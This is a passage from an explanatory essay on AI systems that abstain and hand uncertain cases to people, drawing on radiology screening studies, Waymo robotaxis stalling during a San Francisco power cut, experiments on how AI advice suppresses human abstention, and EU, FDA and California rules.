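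The paper reports the same result as a sensitivity of 99.1%, because the program held back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images. Sensitivity is useful for estimating how many ill patients the program would miss, but someone who receives an automatic "normal" report needs to know how often such reports are wrong. In this test, about one in 13 was wrong. The test was also too small to estimate the rate of dangerous misses precisely. One of the 130 accepted images had a critical finding, which puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at 3.6%.

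The program still compares favourably with people. The hospitals' original reports missed 299 of 1,078 abnormal images, or 28%, by the specialists' standard. Many of these abnormalities were not critical, and the original reports caught 93.5% of the critical ones. Handing an image to a radiologist therefore does not guarantee a correct report.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulated a gate that let software decide the screening examinations it was confident about and referred the uncertain ones to a radiologist. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. When the gate let the software decide 63% of examinations, the combination's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a radiologist alone, and its specificity was 1.0 point higher. A system that is less accurate than a person overall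 can thus be useful on the cases it selects, provided its confidence is higher on the cases it is more likely to get right.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened in Germany. Radiologists who used the AI software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 among those who didn't. Radiologists chose when to use the software and still made the decisions. The result supports using it as an aid, but it can't show how many cancers a gate would miss if nobody looked at the images it accepted.

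All three studies used images from ordinary practice, which vary in many ways and so provide better evidence than a curated test set. None of them measured output stability for individual patients. One could do so by slightly shifting or rotating the accepted images, changing their contrast within the range that occurs in hospitals, and counting how many lose their "normal" label. For the Danish X-rays, this would have needed only the 130 accepted images. If most of the ten errors had flipped but few of the 120 correct labels had, the program could have rejected most of the errors while keeping most of the correct labels.

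### Robotaxis and simultaneous requests for help

Abstaining is harder for a driverless car, because a car that stops in a junction is an obstacle. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars can send remote staff a request for advice in unclear situations. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stood still in the streets.

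Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that some waited too long for a reply, which added to the congestion. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

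The account gives neither a confidence threshold nor the share of crossings that led to a request, so nobody outside the company can work out the gate's coverage. The power cut also didn't test output stability, because the cars needed to behave differently at a dark traffic light. Most of them apparently did, and the failure came from how the gate handled uncertainty.

Each request may have been sensible by itself. The abstention rule used earlier assumes a fixed penalty for abstaining, but here the penalty rose with the number of other cars that were abstaining. If 30 staff can each answer one request a minute, 15 cars asking in the same minute all get a quick reply, but when 600 ask at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. Neither tests on single cars nor the average number of requests per day would reveal this problem.

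In software, if a verification service fails, every agent that depends on it may stop within seconds and hand its task to the same few people. An operator can prepare by simulating a perturbation that affects every system at once and recording the most requests those people receive in any one minute.

A system can respond to an overload by lowering its confidence threshold for acting. If a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 99, the threshold is 0.99 when abstaining loses nothing and 0.79 when the delay loses 20. Although the calculation is correct, the lower threshold allows many more errors in unusual conditions, when the confidence signal is least likely to be calibrated. Making abstention less harmful is usually better. A car that pulls over to the kerb to wait does much less harm than one that waits in the junction, so it can keep the stricter threshold.

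### The people who take over

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person does better than the system would have done. Suppose a gate lets the system act on 800 of 1,000 cases, of which it gets 8 wrong, and a stricter gate lets it act on 600, of which it gets 3 wrong. The stricter gate sends people 200 more cases, including 5 that the system would have got wrong. It reduces total errors only if people get fewer than 5 of those 200 wrong, an error rate below 2.5%.

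The system's own answer could undermine that by influencing the reviewer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI advice was almost always wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

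In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could ask for AI advice declined 6% of the time. In the third experiment, where participants also reported how sure they were, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it might in a search engine, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

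Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, displaying the advice still cut the share of questions they declined to answer from 39% to 7%. In the experiments where they could choose whether to see advice, they asked for it less often when money was at stake, and those with access to advice gave more correct answers.

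These experiments tested whether people abstain, not what they do after an AI system has abstained. They also used film trivia and an adviser that was nearly always wrong, so professionals working in their own field might be better at resisting bad advice. Still, the results suggest a weakness in any handover that shows the reviewer a tentative answer. The operator expects the reviewer to provide a second chance to say "I don't know", but seeing the answer may stop the reviewer from saying it. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's answer might prevent this, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test it.

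Better information about the system's reliability may also help. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) draws on a 272-person study that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the most common method in practice, didn't improve people's decisions. People made better decisions when they saw how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, although they didn't report understanding the system better. The improvement was especially clear when the system was wrong but confident.

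This result fits the idea of a margin for error fairly well. If the system was wrong on 4 of the 10 most similar cases, a doctor has reason to think it could easily be wrong on this patient too, which an overall accuracy of 95% wouldn't reveal. But those cases involve other patients with different correct answers, so their error rate doesn't show whether a small change in this patient's record would flip the diagnosis. A reviewer could use both figures.

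Abstention also changes how people treat the advice an AI system does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. It advised one group on every decision and withheld advice from the other on randomly chosen decisions. The advice was equally good in both groups. Participants who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice when the system sometimes abstained, while the others tended to accept less.

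Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion, and over many decisions they tire of this and accept less advice. A system that gives advice less often spares them some of this work. Less confident people find the decision itself hard, so getting less advice doesn't make it easier for them.

Accepting more advice helped in this experiment because the advice was always sound. A real gate also lets through some confident errors, and self-described experts might accept more of those too. People who lack confidence might benefit less from correct advice. An operator who adds a gate should therefore measure people's final decisions, because a lower selective risk among the system's answers doesn't guarantee fewer errors overall.

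### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets general duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI in many medical devices. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The people who oversee a system must be able to ignore or override its outputs and to stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties take effect in stages.

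The Act requires the manufacturer of an X-ray program to show that the program is robust, but the Act itself doesn't specify a flip rate, a confidence threshold or a list of perturbations. It leaves open, for example, whether the program must be tested on images shifted by a centimetre. Road vehicles mostly fall under separate European rules on vehicle approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software and lets manufacturers agree on certain later changes with it in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Such a plan suits a gate well because it can require recalibration and a new stability test after every model update. California requires driverless cars to have a communication link to a remote operator and to be able to reach a safe state on their own if their driving system fails. During a power cut, however, the link is of little use unless enough operators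 are available to answer.
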